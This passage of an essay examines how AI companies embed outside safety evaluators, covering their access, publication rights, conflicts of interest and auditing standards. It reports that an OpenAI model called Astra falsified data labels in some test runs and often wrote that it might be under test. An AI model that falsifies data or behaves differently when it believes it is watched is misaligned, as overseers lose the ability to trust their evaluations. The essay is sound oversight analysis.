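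Conversations with employees are more restricted. In MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

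In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes another of Apollo's terms. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't find the logs, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report that the monitor was off.

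The rule keeps rumors out of the report. It also lets the company filter bad news that an employee has already taken outside the reporting chain. An engineer who knows OpenAI will hear about a conversation may decide not to have it.

OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly as an essential part of the deal. Transluce has a similar right, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Under those terms, an assessor who had found in August that Astra might have Critical cyber capability could have told the board committee, which receives the full findings. The assessor couldn't have told the public, because the model was still in development.

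According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before the assessors publish. This delay makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but less sense when the finding is that OpenAI was too confident about something, because the company could correct the overconfident claim before readers learned it had made one.

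OpenAI's conflict-of-interest rules include disclosures and cooling-off periods. Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the people Transluce sends. Goodfire's position is more awkward because, according to a report in The Information cited by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks much like contract work. The assessment may well help OpenAI make its models safer, but work done mainly for the company's own researchers is a weak check on what it tells outsiders.

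### How Anthropic chooses its reviewers

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access much like its own staff's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Even so, METR's position is much stronger than in March, when Anthropic could have blocked its review altogether.

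In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says reviewers should know how evaluations of frontier models can go wrong, and should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

Anthropic has also chosen the consulting firm Accenture, which is a less comfortable fit. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years. They had already set up a joint group in December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. Accenture is big enough not to depend on Anthropic, but it can sell Claude to clients more easily if Claude looks safe.

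Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for at least one outside reviewer who is "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested" to review the company's Risk Reports once its models cross the threshold for automated research. METR's reviews before that point appear to have been voluntary.

Anthropic itself judges when it has crossed the threshold, and its differing statements in November make it unclear whether the requirement now applies. This hardly matters while METR is working in Anthropic's offices anyway, but it would if the two stopped cooperating.

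The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, but it is unclear whether it ever has. Both of METR's sabotage reviews began when Anthropic sent it a draft, and METR doesn't mention the Trust in its account of either. A request from the Trust would be more valuable than another invitation from management, because the reviewers would get their access from a body that has no release to defend.

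### Reviewers who can lose their access

When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September, he compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally have a conflict of interest after living with or dating someone they were auditing.

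METR's two reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research show that it has been more willing to disagree than this criticism suggests. But in both, it accepted that the overall risk was low, as it had in the two sabotage reviews.

The value of an outside reviewer's endorsement depends on how often the reviewer would have disagreed with a rating that was too low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a rating is too low, and reviewers endorse sound ratings 95% of the time. If a reviewer would endorse a rating that is too low 40% of the time, an endorsement reduces the chance that the rating is too low to about 10%. If fear of losing access raises that 40% to 80%, an endorsement reduces the chance only to about 17%.

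Reviews have also come too late to affect releases. Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, and METR published its review in October. METR received the draft on Opus 4.6 six days after that model's release. Evaluators who start earlier may get too little time. Apollo Research had three days to test a nearly finished version of Astra. That version falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for an earlier OpenAI model, but in 41% to 51% of samples it wrote that it might be in a test. Because of this and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

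Embedded reviewers could start while a model is still in training. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and clear ways to escalate a concern. Continuous assessment needs a lot of staff, and few people have the skills. METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a weakness in its methods could affect what the public learns about both companies. But a company that threw METR out would struggle to find an equally credible replacement, which gives METR some leverage.

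### Auditing standards and the European code

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, has published a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1. Transluce will use the standard to describe the conditions it worked under at OpenAI. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, finds large gaps in the standard's conflict-of-interest rules, which don't cover evaluators' recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. In his hypothetical example, a company offers an evaluator a job at four times their salary while they are still evaluating the company.

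A ban on taking such jobs for a year or two would help but would also make recruitment harder. Bak-Coleman doesn't think AEF-1 can deal with the other pressure he describes, that an evaluator may go easy on a company in the hope of being invited back. Removing that pressure would require changing who invites the evaluators.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 people, calls for evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. It also calls for companies to embed several organizations and let them report where they disagree with one another and with employees. OpenAI's ban on publishing results about internal models denies evaluators full editorial control, and Accenture's joint business with Anthropic looks like the kind of tie the signatories wanted to exclude.

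In January 2026, AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, proposed grading audits by how much assurance they provide. The lowest grade is a short review of particular systems, and the highest is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. METR's sabotage reviews would probably rank near the bottom, because METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust.

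The European Union's code of practice is firmer about whether outsiders take part. Companies that sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test any model that could pose a systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and couldn't appoint any. The code suggests searching through, for example, a public call lasting 20 business days. The second exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, but a company that offered poor terms might get no applicants and still comply.

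Signatories also have to give the evaluators' available reports to the EU's AI Office, or explain why they used no outside evaluator. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Such appointments are closer to the Gujarat system than anything the companies have offered, because the company under review doesn't choose the experts.

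A full version of that system would be easy to design. AI companies would pay into a common fund, a regulator would assign reviewers at random, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the tests on the same version of the model. This could work for test scores or for counts of misbehavior in a fixed set of transcripts. It wouldn't work for a judgment that a catastrophe is "very unlikely", because nobody can check that by repeating a measurement. Because only a handful of organizations are qualified, random assignment would not change much at first.

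Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator punished the worst plants. When a reviewer finds that an AI company has understated a risk, the company's own executives and directors usually still decide what to do next.
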